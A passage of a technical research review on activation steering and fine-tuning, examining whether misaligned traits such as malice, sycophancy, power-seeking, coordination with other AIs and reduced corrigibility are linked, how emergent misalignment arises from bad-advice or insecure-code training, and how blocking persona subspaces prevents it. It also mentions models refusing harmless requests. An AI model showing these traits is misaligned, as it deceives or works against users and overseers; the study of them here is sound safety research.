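Feng and colleagues describe their vectors as approximately orthogonal and causally independent. Their main evidence is that extraversion changed by no more than 1.2 points when they varied compassion and kept the outgoing vector fixed. This shows independence for one pair, but it provides little evidence about pairs that overlap strongly, such as calm and dependable at 0.75.

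High cosines do sometimes come with strong interference. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 2 7B Chat along two directions at once and measured interference, which is how much the score for one trait varied as they changed the strength of the other. Seeking power and coordinating with other AIs had a cosine of 0.87, but the interference was 2.17 for power and only 1.24 for coordination. Corrigibility and wealth-seeking had a cosine of only 0.30, yet the interference with corrigibility was 1.29. Across the 14 combinations they report, interference correlates with the cosine at about 0.70. This is much stronger than in the study of 67 behaviours, although it comes from only seven distinct pairs.

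Their remedy reduced average interference among strongly overlapping pairs from 1.51 to 0.83. Despite its name, it still moves the activation along the original, overlapping directions. It changes only the distance moved along each one, calculated so that the activation ends up at chosen coordinates for both traits. Setting the traits one after another without this calculation reduced interference to 0.98 for the trait set first and 0.36 for the trait set second. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from setting a position rather than adding a fixed push, and the main benefit of the joint calculation is that the order no longer matters.

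A low cosine is not evidence that two traits are independent. A high cosine doesn't determine how large a side effect will be, though a very large cosine, positive or negative, gives some information about the side effect's sign. In Ong and colleagues' data, among the tenth of pairs whose cosines were largest in magnitude, the cosine and the side effect had the same sign in 66–75% of cases.

### How later layers can join separate directions

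Directions at right angles in one layer don't have to stay that way. Suppose that over a small range the next few layers act like the matrix

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0.1&-0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The layers turn a push along (1, 0) into (1, 0.1) and a push along (0, 1) into (1, −0.1). The two pushes started at right angles and now have a cosine of 0.98. Any behaviour that depends only on the first coordinate at the later layer will respond equally to both. This could be how separate vectors for autonomy and tool use both lead a model to stop asking questions. Layers can also reduce the overlap between directions, which might explain the nervous and careless vectors.

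Ong and colleagues used this idea to forecast side effects without steering. They collected between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers per model and fitted a matrix $W$ that predicts activations four or five layers downstream from those at the steering layer. They also trained a probe $\mathbf r_b$ at the later layer to predict the judge's score for each behaviour. The forecast is

$$\hat M_{ab}=(W\mathbf d_a)\cdot\mathbf r_b,$$

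so $W^\top\mathbf r_b$ serves as an estimate of the gradient $\mathbf g_b$. This forecast isn't symmetric and can therefore predict opposite effects.

Modelling the later layers helps to rank side effects, but it doesn't yet replace measuring them. The forecasts had average rank correlations of 0.27–0.39 with the measured side effects, compared with 0.14–0.28 for the plain cosine. This is still well short of the limit of about 0.8–0.9 set by noise in the measurements. Most of the remaining error came from the probes, not from $W$. For its strongest predictions, the method got the sign right in 68–78% of cases, which is statistically indistinguishable from the cosine's result on its own strongest predictions.

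Other steering research also points to later layers. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) found that refusal vectors built by different methods work through a shared circuit downstream, and *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that many geometrically distinct vectors produce the same outputs. However, different vectors do not always have the same effect. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), two vectors trained to be at right angles to one that improved reasoning did not perform as well.

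### Could the judge be confusing the traits?

These results depend on a language model that scores the text, except for Yap's counts of tool calls and Ogasawara and colleagues' main scores, which come from the tested model's preference between two fixed answers. If GPT-4o-mini gives a cheerful, curious answer higher scores for openness, extraversion and agreeableness alike, the scores will show side effects that are not in the text. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) notes that judge models often conflate distinct criteria, such as fluency and relevance.

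Psychologists call this a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in essay scoring as the correlation between trait scores that remains after accounting for real differences between essays. The correlation averaged 0.26 across judge models and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. On two sets of essays with human scores for the same traits, no judge model had a stronger halo effect than the worse of the two human raters, so replacing the judge with people might not solve the problem.

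Ong and colleagues checked whether their judge confused the behaviours with one another by having it score unsteered answers for the same 67 behaviours. If it did, those scores should have moved together too. The strongest common pattern accounted for only 8.6–10.0% of the variance in unsteered text, compared with about 64% in side effects. The judge can evidently distinguish most of the behaviours, so they change together because of steering.

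That 64% pattern runs from elaborate answers to terse ones, so it could partly reflect length. Longer answers have more room for examples, caveats and suggestions, and a judge may also reward length itself. Length alone explained 11–19% of the variance in side effects. When the researchers adjusted for the usual relation between length and score in unsteered answers, the pattern remained and became slightly more dominant. It therefore seems to reflect a real change in how much the model elaborates. This still complicates a study of traits, since two directions may appear linked only because both make the model say more.

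A second judge from a different model family largely agreed with the first, with a rank correlation of 0.93. This rules out quirks of a single judge but not errors that both share. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that high agreement between judges is not evidence that they measure the right thing. Comparison with a human rater was less reassuring, as the judge reached the agreed threshold on only four of 15 behaviours. The rater was one of the researchers, who rated the answers by correcting drafts from a language model.

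Feng and colleagues found better agreement between their judge and three human experts, whose average ratings had a mean correlation of 0.91 with the judge's. But both comparisons consider one trait at a time, so they test whether the judge gives more nervous answers higher scores for nervousness, not whether nervousness wrongly raises the scores for carelessness. A direct test would be to edit an answer so that only one trait changes, then check that the scores for the others stay the same.

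If a judge scores trait $b$ higher whenever a response shows more of trait $a$, and the reverse, both side effects will be positive. This simple halo can't explain pairs with opposite side effects. Those would require a more complicated error, such as scoring thorough responses as more honest about uncertainty but scoring responses that are honest about uncertainty as less thorough.

### Does steering leave the model's normal range?

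The other main objection is that steering may put a model in a state it would never reach otherwise. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, under realistic assumptions, the probability that any prompt produces exactly the same activations as steering is zero. This gives the objection only limited support, because steered activations can still be very close to those a prompt produces.

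How far activations are steered matters more. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tested steering on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering in a straight line between days gave less natural outputs than following the curved path on which the days' activations lie. Trait directions are straight lines too, so a strong push along one may cause side effects by leaving the curve rather than by changing the trait.

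The usual control is to steer with a random direction. In Ong and colleagues' study, random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points at 7.5 times the normal strength, although they tested only six cases. This control is easy to pass, because a random direction in thousands of dimensions will be nearly at right angles to almost everything the later layers respond to. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared task vectors with a random direction and with vectors for other tasks, all of the same length. In Qwen, the correct vector had an effect of 0.54 and the random one 0.18, but three vectors for other tasks had effects between 0.61 and 0.67. In Llama, only the correct vector worked well. A good control for trait steering would therefore include directions for unrelated traits and styles at the same strength.

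Starting with weak steering also helps. Ong and colleagues limited the strength so that the unsteered model's perplexity on the steered text rose by no more than 20%, and found that most side effects grew roughly in proportion to the strength. An effect that is visible at low strength and grows steadily is unlikely to come only from steering too strongly.

For research on fine-tuning, the relevant steering strengths are those that move activations as far as fine-tuning does. Two of Nghiem and colleagues' Llama variants had moved by about half the length of the base model's average activation. In Ong and colleagues' study, the maximum steering strengths were 0.3–0.8 of the typical activation length in Qwen but at most 0.1 in the Gemma models. Steering may therefore move a model either less far or further than fine-tuning does. A researcher who has already measured the activation shifts can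 choose steering strengths that cover the same distances, so that the side effects seen under steering apply to the variants under study.

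## Intervening during fine-tuning to test whether traits are linked

Steering changes a trained model's activations but not its weights, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights in whatever way lowers the training loss. So even if steering towards malice makes a model more sycophantic, fine-tuning on malicious data might increase malice without increasing sycophancy. A stronger test is to block the malice direction while the model trains on malicious data and see whether sycophancy still rises. Researchers have run this kind of test on emergent misalignment as a whole, but apparently not yet in full on a pair of specific traits.

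### Why steering a finished model isn't enough

A direction can control a trait without being the main thing the model uses to produce it. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, compared the two in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Steering against a sycophancy direction $\mathbf d$ lowered the average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7. To find out how much of the model's unsteered sycophancy runs along $\mathbf d$, they gave it the same questions under an instruction to be sycophantic (activations $\mathbf h^{+}$) and under the opposite instruction ($\mathbf h^{-}$). They then copied only the coordinate along $\mathbf d$ from the second run into the first:

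$$\mathbf h^{+}\leftarrow\mathbf h^{+}+\mathbf d\,\mathbf d^\top(\mathbf h^{-}-\mathbf h^{+}).$$

Copying only the activation's coordinate along the steering direction removed 30% of the instruction's effect on the model's preference for sycophantic answers. Copying everything except that coordinate removed 49%, and copying the whole activation removed 81%. Much of the sycophancy therefore lies outside the direction that steers it well. For refusal, by contrast, restoring a single coordinate recovered 94% of the signal lost when the researchers disabled connections that the model needs to refuse.

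A layer adds its output $F(\mathbf x)$ to its input $\mathbf x$. Steering shifts the sum, while fine-tuning the layer changes only $F$. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows that the two interventions can therefore express different functions.

The effects of steering and fine-tuning sometimes coincide. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) studied student models that pick up a trait by training on number sequences from a teacher model whose system prompt induces it. Fine-tuning shifted each student's activations in a direction closely aligned with the teacher's steering vector for that trait. When the teacher was neutral, the alignment stayed at about 0.1. How well steering predicts the effects of fine-tuning therefore depends on the trait and the data.

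### One misalignment direction or several?

If fine-tuning on very different data always moved a model along the same direction, that direction would be a good candidate for what links its bad behaviours. Soligo and colleagues (2025) argued for this in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. They extracted a direction from a misaligned model by subtracting its mean activation on aligned answers from its mean activation on misaligned ones. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the directions from models fine-tuned on different datasets mostly had cosines above 0.8 with one another, and that intervening on the direction could induce or reduce misalignment. The cosines are meaningful because the models shared one base checkpoint, but for the same reason the result is weak evidence about other models.

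Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with more varied data, rewriting some datasets in a different format with the same content. For example, a question about whether supplements affect blood donation became a request to complete a function. For each pair of datasets, the table gives the cosine similarity between the direction from a model trained on one and the direction from a model trained on the other, averaged over all layers.

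| Base model | Training datasets | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
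| Qwen 2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and the aesthetic tastes as code | −0.12 |

The directions agree when both datasets look like ordinary conversation, but agreement falls sharply when one looks like code, even if the content is the same.

The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the one found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. The two directions are almost at right angles, so removing one leaves at least 99% of the other's squared length intact. The increase must come from something else that the code direction encodes in the medical model, perhaps something that normally restrains bad answers. The main comparison did not include removing a random direction as a control, so removing other directions at that layer might also have a similar effect.

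The measured similarity between directions from different advice datasets depends on the metric. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found a cosine of 0.57 between the directions for financial and extreme-sports advice in Qwen2.5-32B. It dropped to 0.04 when they rescaled the activations by their covariance, which stops a few high-variance coordinates from dominating. On the rescaled measure, the closest pair was medical advice and insecure code, with a cosine of 0.27, while repeat runs on the same code data had cosines of 0.75–0.84. Removing the medical model's own direction cut misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, but removing the code direction did not suppress it.

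Nadaf, however, found that variants of Qwen2.5-14B trained on medical, financial and sports advice moved in nearly the same direction. They scored 0.90 on an index of how much they shared, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. All three datasets are conversational advice, so this fits the pattern in the table. It seems safest to treat the directions as partly shared, and not to assume that a direction from one dataset will work for a model trained on another.

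Li and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't need a common direction. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the base model's activations. The closer a prompt was, the more misaligned the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misalignment. When they told the base model to be evil instead, they found no consistent relation between the two. This is another possible source of false links between traits. If two traits have similar test prompts, those prompts will be close to some datasets and far from others in the same way, and both scores may rise and fall together for that reason alone.

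### Blocking the persona subspace throughout training

To block a subspace, a researcher removes it from the residual stream on every pass through the model during training:

$$\mathbf h\leftarrow\mathbf h-QQ^\top\mathbf h,$$

where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Blocking the malice direction (1, 0) turns the activation (3, 4) into (0, 4). However much the earlier layers raise the first coordinate, the later layers receive zero, so raising it can't reduce the training loss. As *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) points out, the projection applies to the backward pass as well, and the model therefore learns its task without using the blocked directions.

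Casademunt and colleagues introduced this method in 2025 as concept ablation fine-tuning. They used principal components and sparse autoencoders to find the directions to block, then tested the trained model with the block removed. Drake and Eberstadt report that the method reduced misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

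Nadaf extracted a persona subspace from the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using prompts that describe the writer as reckless or careful, and blocked it during fine-tuning. Nadaf fixed the subspace before training any misaligned model, so it can't simply be a description of what fine-tuning did. After ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice, 27.7% of answers were misaligned. Blocking the persona subspace throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate to 0.0%, with no misaligned answers to any of the 83 groups of test questions. Blocking a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left the rate at 27.5%.

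The rate was still 0.0% after Nadaf removed the subspace's overlap with the direction for the model's usual role as an assistant. That overlap is considerable (a mean cosine of 0.565), but the result shows that the block didn't work just by disrupting that role.

Adding the subspace to the untouched model made it give misaligned answers. The rate rose steadily with steering strength, from 0.3% to 5.6%, 19.8% and then 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers stayed coherent. At the highest strength, the steered model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned one on seven of eight standard questions.

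The timing of the block made a big difference. When Nadaf removed the subspace from a model that had already finished its bad fine-tuning, misalignment fell by only 36%. A researcher who tested only the finished model would have concluded that the subspace plays a modest part. In another experiment, Nadaf removed the subspace from the weight updates but left the activations alone, which made almost no difference (26.6% against 26.7%). Misalignment seems to depend on whether the model can use the subspace while it trains, not on whether its weights change along those directions.

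### What the block also removed

The experiment has an important flaw, which Nadaf acknowledges. The blocked model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained on, and its score for this narrow behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000. If the model never learned to be reckless in one field, it is less surprising that it wasn't reckless in others. This score and the main result also both come from the same judge's alignment ratings, so they are not independent. The block may have removed a misaligned character or the model's ability to play any bad character.

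The random control is also a weak test, as it is in steering, because the random subspace matched the persona subspace in number of dimensions but not in how much of the model's normal activity it contains. All the results come from a single 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with LoRA.

Two other studies suggest that a gentler or narrower block can preserve the trained behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt blocked a single direction while they trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, then removed the block for testing. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they blocked a random direction. The model wrote insecure code nearly as often as it did with the random block (8.0% against 10.4%). They ran each condition only once.

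Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a penalty instead of a projection. They picked 20 sparse-autoencoder features that could both cause misalignment in the original Llama 3.1 8B and repair it in a misaligned variant. For features that rise with misalignment, the penalty is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{block}}=\sum_k\max\bigl(0,\;z_k-z_k^{\text{base}}\bigr)^2,$$

averaged over training tokens, where $z_k$ is the feature's value in the model under training and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ its value in the original. It costs nothing unless a feature exceeds its original level. A mirror-image term covers features that fall.

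The features came from a model trained on bad financial advice, but penalising them also reduced misalignment in six other domains. On average, misalignment fell by 93%, while the narrow bad behaviour fell by only about 4% in relative terms. Penalising random features did not reduce misalignment. So the narrow and broad behaviours are at least partly separable, even when both consist of bad advice.

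With more epochs of training, however, misalignment gradually returned. Repeating the search revealed new features in the same layer that could steer the model towards misalignment, and penalising the old and new features together kept misalignment lower. A trait that persists despite a block may therefore arise through features the block didn't cover. If sycophancy still rises when the malice direction is blocked, the two traits may be independent, or the block may have been too narrow.

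### Why subtracting a direction isn't the same as blocking it

Chen and colleagues proposed a different intervention, preventative steering, which adds a trait's vector during training and removes it afterwards. A simple model shows why this can work. Suppose that fitting the data requires a malice coordinate of 3 and that the original model has 0. In ordinary fine-tuning, the weights have to supply all 3. If the researcher adds 2 throughout training, the weights need to supply only 1, and that 1 remains when the researcher stops adding. If the researcher subtracts 2 instead, the weights have to supply 5, and the finished model is more malicious than ordinary fine-tuning would have made it.

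Drake and Eberstadt found that steering Qwen2.5-7B away from the misalignment direction during training on bad medical advice raised misaligned answers from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three seeds. Steering along random directions of the same length gave 15.5–19.4%. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, found the same pattern for sycophancy in three Qwen3.5 models. At modest strengths, adding a sycophancy feature during training on sycophantic answers made the finished model less sycophantic, and subtracting it made the model more sycophantic.

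Projection and steering can both show that a direction matters, but projection is easier to interpret as a test of links between traits. Under projection, changing the activations' coordinate along that direction cannot help the model fit the training data, whereas the outcome of steering depends on its strength and sign.

### What remains unknown about pairs of traits

The blocking experiments are good evidence that broad misalignment depends on a component that many kinds of bad training data have in common. They don't show that any two traits are linked, because Nadaf measured only the share of answers that a judge rated as clearly misaligned, which counts malice, dishonesty and recklessness together.

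Scoring each trait separately wouldn't be enough either, because the blocked subspace has several dimensions. Suppose malice lies along (1, 0, 0) and sycophancy along (0, 1, 0), and the training data push the model along both independently. Blocking the plane containing both directions prevents both traits from changing, even though neither affects the other. To test whether the traits are linked, the researcher has to block one and leave the other free to change.

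### A two-way test

For traits $A$ and $B$, the researcher trains the model on data that teach $A$ while blocking the direction for $A$. After training, the researcher removes the block and measures $B$. If $\Delta B$ is the change in trait $B$ from the base model, the share of that change that depends on $A$'s direction is

$$m_{A\to B}=1-\frac{\Delta B\text{ with }A\text{ blocked}}{\Delta B\text{ with a random direction blocked}}.$$

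A value near 1 means that $B$ hardly changes unless the model can use $A$'s direction, and a value near 0 means that $B$ changes about as much without it. With broad misalignment as $B$, Drake and Eberstadt's single-direction experiment gives 1 − 1.6/4.4 = 0.64. The researcher then reverses the roles, training on data for $B$ with $B$'s direction blocked and measuring $A$.

| $B$ after training on $A$'s data with $A$ blocked | $A$ after training on $B$'s data with $B$ blocked | Most likely reading |
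|---|---|---|
| Hardly changes | Hardly changes | The traits affect each other, or both depend on a shared component |
| Hardly changes | Still changes | $A$ affects $B$, but not the reverse |
| Still changes | Still changes | The data teach both traits separately, or the block is too narrow |

The test is worth running in both directions because one trait often affects another more than the reverse, as both the side effects of steering and the spillover between trained traits show. The test can also distinguish a link inside the model from training data that teach both traits, which correlations across variants can't do. For example, if the data teach both malice and flattery, blocking malice won't stop the model from learning flattery.

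The test makes sense only if training on $A$'s data changes $B$ without the block, which isn't guaranteed. For example, *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning for sycophancy did not increase misalignment. Experimenters also need to check that the block prevented $A$ from developing, by measuring $A$ in behaviour as well as along the blocked direction.

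The experiment also needs a control for overlap between the two directions. If the malice direction is (1, 0) and the sycophancy direction is (0.6, 0.8), blocking the malice direction removes 36% of the sycophancy direction's squared length. This could limit sycophancy during training even if malice had no effect on it. The random control direction should therefore overlap with the sycophancy direction by the same amount, as $0.6\,\mathbf d_B+0.8\,\mathbf r$ does, where $\mathbf d_B$ is the sycophancy direction and $\mathbf r$ is a random unit vector perpendicular to it. Ideally, $\mathbf r$ should come from directions in which the model's activations normally vary, so that the control removes about as much activity as the real block.

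If both halves of the test suggest a link, the researcher can use another fine-tuning run to test whether the overlap between the two directions is responsible. The part of the malice direction perpendicular to sycophancy, rescaled to unit length, is (0.8, −0.6). If sycophancy still rises as usual when the researcher blocks only this part, the overlap is probably responsible for the link.

A pair of traits requires 30 fine-tuning runs if each trait has one unblocked run, one blocked run and three runs with random directions, each done with three seeds. Seven traits would require 105 runs if they all shared the same random directions, about twice as many as Nghiem and colleagues used for their main component. Those runs would cover all 42 ordered pairs, because the researcher can score every variant for every trait.

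### The nearest existing studies

No published study seems to have run both halves of this test. The closest is by Wang, Zou and Wu, who intervened on sycophancy and measured refusal of harmful requests, with three random features as controls. They added the sycophancy feature during training instead of blocking it, and they didn't intervene on refusal and measure sycophancy.

In the largest model, this lowered the sycophancy rate by 53.5 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, but raised refusal by only 1.7 points. In the smallest, sycophancy fell by 43.0 points and refusal fell by 7.1. Subtracting the feature made all three models more sycophantic with little effect on refusal, and random features could match the gains in refusal. The lack of a link is more notable because the researchers used harmful requests as one of the seven kinds of prompt for finding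 the sycophancy feature.

The researchers got a different result when they added a sentence to each harmful request, appealing to trust or disappointment and urging the model to comply. Ordinary fine-tuning on sycophantic answers reduced refusal of these requests by 7.8 to 27.7 points. In the largest model, adding the feature during training eliminated about 95% of this drop. But giving in to a user's pressure is close to the definition of sycophancy, so the experiment may have measured one trait twice. The researchers also selected which training settings to report, and some of those settings were exploratory.

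If an intervention on one trait also changes another, the two traits aren't necessarily linked. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* reports that when a hallucination vector was added during training on hallucinated answers, the success rate of harmful requests on a standard benchmark fell from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 91.2% to 6.3% in Qwen2.5-14B. But the finished models still hallucinated at least 70% of the time, and most of the improvement in refusal came at steering strengths where hallucination was above 96%. The vector must therefore have affected refusal in some way other than by reducing hallucination. The experiments used single runs and no random vector for comparison, so it isn't clear that the effect was specific to a hallucination vector.

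## Comparing activation scores with questionnaires and judged behaviour

A researcher can measure traits in a set of variants with activation scores, a questionnaire, and a judge model that grades the variants' answers to open questions. If malice and sycophancy rise together by all three methods, an error in only one method can't explain it. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, worked out how to make this comparison for tests of human traits.

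### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Separating real differences in the traits from method variance requires several traits and several methods. The researcher measures each trait with every method and correlates every pair of scores.

The matrix then contains same-trait correlations (one trait, two methods), within-method correlations (two traits, one method) and crossed correlations (two traits, two methods). Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

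- Same-trait correlations should be clearly above zero.
- Each same-trait correlation should exceed the crossed correlations that involve either of its scores.
- It should ideally exceed the within-method correlations too.
- The pattern of relations among the traits should be the same throughout the matrix.

One of the datasets they re-examined shows why a single method can mislead. In interviews with 57 people, attitudes towards their father and their boss had a correlation of 0.64, which looks like evidence of a general attitude to authority. But the interview score for the father had a correlation of only 0.19 with the checklist score for the boss, and the interview score for the boss had a correlation of 0.08 with the checklist score for the father. The interview and checklist scores for the boss had a correlation of −0.10, so at least one of the methods was not measuring that attitude.

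*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applies these requirements to language models and reports an average same-trait correlation of 0.73. In tests on two further datasets, respectfulness and emotional volatility always met the requirements, but creative imagination and intellectual curiosity were often not distinguishable from other traits. Reporting the result for each trait is therefore better than reporting an average.

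### Two traits and three methods

Suppose a researcher measures malice and sycophancy in many variants with a questionnaire, a judge and activation scores. The trait being measured accounts for half of the variance in each score. Each method also adds the same error to both of its scores, and these errors are unrelated across methods. In one case, the traits are unrelated and the shared error accounts for another 40% of the variance. In another, the traits have a correlation of 0.6 and the shared error accounts for only 10%. The remaining variance in both cases is noise.

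The lower left half of the table gives the correlations in the first case, and the upper right half gives those in the second.

| | Questionnaire: malice | Questionnaire: sycophancy | Judge: malice | Judge: sycophancy | Activations: malice | Activations: sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire: malice | – | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Questionnaire: sycophancy | 0.40 | – | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
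| Judge: malice | 0.50 | 0.00 | – | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Judge: sycophancy | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 | – | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Activations: malice | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | – | 0.40 |
| Activations: sycophancy | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 | – |

A researcher with only one method would find a correlation of 0.40 between the traits whether they are unrelated or change together. The same-trait correlations are also identical in the two cases. Only the crossed correlations differ, at 0 when the traits are unrelated and 0.30 when they change together.

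The crossed correlations understate the relation between the traits, because each score is only half trait. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the scores for trait $A$ by methods 1 and 2, and likewise for $B$, the size of the correlation between the traits themselves is

$$|\rho_{AB}|=\sqrt{\frac{r(A_1,B_2)\,r(A_2,B_1)}{r(A_1,A_2)\,r(B_1,B_2)}}.$$

In the second case, this gives 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, the true value. Marsh et al. extend Campbell and Fiske's framework with latent correlations, which serve the same purpose.

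In the first case, the apparent link between malice and sycophancy comes entirely from the methods. In the second, the traits do change together across the variants, though not necessarily because of entanglement. Campbell and Fiske faced a similar problem with a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both verbal and pictorial questions. A general factor accounted for an estimated 61% of the systematic variance, but it could equally have been practical experience or skill at taking multiple-choice tests. They concluded that interpreting the factor would require adding traits and methods that differed more.

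### When activation scores count as a separate method

The formula works only if the methods' errors are uncorrelated. Suppose that in the first case the errors of the judge and the activation scores have a correlation of 0.5. This adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to every correlation between the two methods. The crossed correlations rise from 0 to 0.2 and the same-trait correlations from 0.5 to 0.7, so the formula gives a correlation of 0.29 between unrelated traits. The shared error also makes the activation scores look better validated, because it raises their correlation with the judge's scores.

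Activation scores and behavioural tests can easily share errors. If the same judge picks the responses that define a direction and later grades the variants, the way it identifies sycophancy affects both measurements. If a researcher uses a trait description that mixes sycophancy with warmth both to write the contrasting prompts and to instruct the judge, that mixture also affects both. Using the same test questions for both methods can make both results depend on the peculiarities of those questions.

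Two directions from the same pipeline count as one method. For example, a mean-difference direction and a trained probe built from the same responses will inherit the same flaws. Their agreement is closer to what Campbell and Fiske call reliability, because they define reliability as agreement between very similar measurements and validity as agreement between very different ones. Campbell and Fiske also treat independence as a matter of degree. A sparse-autoencoder feature found without the contrasting prompts would be somewhat more independent of a persona vector, though both depend on the same activations.

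Adding one behavioural test does not correct the error caused by overlapping directions. The earlier directions for malice and sycophancy have a cosine of 0.6. Suppose fine-tuning moves variants along them by independent amounts $a_1$ and $a_2$, each with variance 1, and a perfect judge scores malice as $a_1$ and sycophancy as $a_2$. The activation score for sycophancy is $0.6a_1+a_2$, so it correlates at 0.51 with judged malice. The other crossed correlation is also 0.51, and the same-trait correlations are 0.86, so the formula gives 0.6 even though the traits are independent. Whitening could reduce this error, but only under assumptions about the shifts. A third method that doesn't use activations would reveal the error, because its crossed correlations with the judge would be zero.

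### Ratings and probes in the same conversations

Martorell and Bianchi compared eight models' ratings of their own states with probes for the same states. The models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had between 1 and 27 billion parameters. Each had 100 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user. After every response, the researchers prompted the model to rate its happiness, interest, focus or impulsivity from 0 to 9. They asked each question separately and left it out of the continuing conversation. They calculated the rating as the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each.

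The study took two probe scores, one averaged over the model's response before the question and one at the token where its answer to the question begins. The first score hardly agreed with the ratings. When it was one standard deviation higher, the rating was only 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations higher, depending on the state. Over the ten turns, the ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the probe scores for them fell.

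Probe readings taken after the question were more strongly associated with the ratings, at 0.09 to 0.33. But these readings come from the same pass through the model that produces the rating, so the probe may partly detect the number the model is about to give. Even then, a rating was most closely associated with its own state's probe in only 9 of 32 model-state combinations.

On average, ratings of different states correlated at 0.23, compared with −0.10 for the probe scores before the question and 0.02 after it. The figures for individual pairs vary a lot:

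| States | Ratings | Probes before the question | Probes after the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing and interest | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Wellbeing and focus | 0.42 | −0.05 | 0.16 |
| Interest and focus | 0.44 | −0.02 | 0.24 |
| Wellbeing and impulsivity | 0.10 | −0.25 | −0.26 |
| Interest and impulsivity | 0.11 | −0.53 | −0.17 |
| Focus and impulsivity | −0.03 | −0.27 | −0.14 |

The averages make the probes look less correlated than they are, because positive and negative values cancel. If impulsivity is scored in reverse, as a tendency to plan, the average becomes 0.17 for the ratings and 0.25 for the probes before the question. The individual pairs are more informative. Five of the six correlations between ratings are positive, as expected if a model tends to give higher numbers at some turns whatever the question. The probes could also produce false correlations, because the directions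 for wellbeing and interest had cosines of 0.23 to 0.54, and the impulsivity direction pointed away from those for interest and focus. Since either method could produce false correlations, neither can serve as the standard for judging the other.

Activation scores also depend on the format of the prompt. Like the question about response length mentioned earlier, the rating question moved the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. Subtracting the base model's score would remove a constant shift, but the question also changed the order of the scores. Readings at the start of consecutive responses had a median correlation of 0.50, whereas a reading after the rating question correlated at only 0.12 with one after the user's real next message. Activations recorded while a model fills in a questionnaire may therefore be weak evidence of its activations in normal use.

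These are correlations across conversation turns, whereas co-movement is a correlation across variants. Two states that are unrelated from turn to turn could still change together under fine-tuning. Similarly, a person's cheerfulness and concentration may vary independently from hour to hour even if cheerful people generally concentrate better.

### Self-description and behaviour in 25 models

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared questionnaire scores with ratings by judge models and people. The questionnaire had 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and each model answered it 30 times. The 240 agree–disagree items yielded five highly reliable traits. Three judge models then rated 2,500 answers to open-ended prompts on these five traits, and 151 people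 did the same for a sample of the answers.

| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judges agreed fairly well with each other, but neither agreed much with the models' descriptions of themselves. Guardedness, which covers caution and refusal, is the clearest case because people and judges agreed on it most. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average. Verbosity is a partial exception, but the confidence interval still includes zero, and self-reported verbosity had a correlation of only 0.12 with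 the number of words a model wrote.

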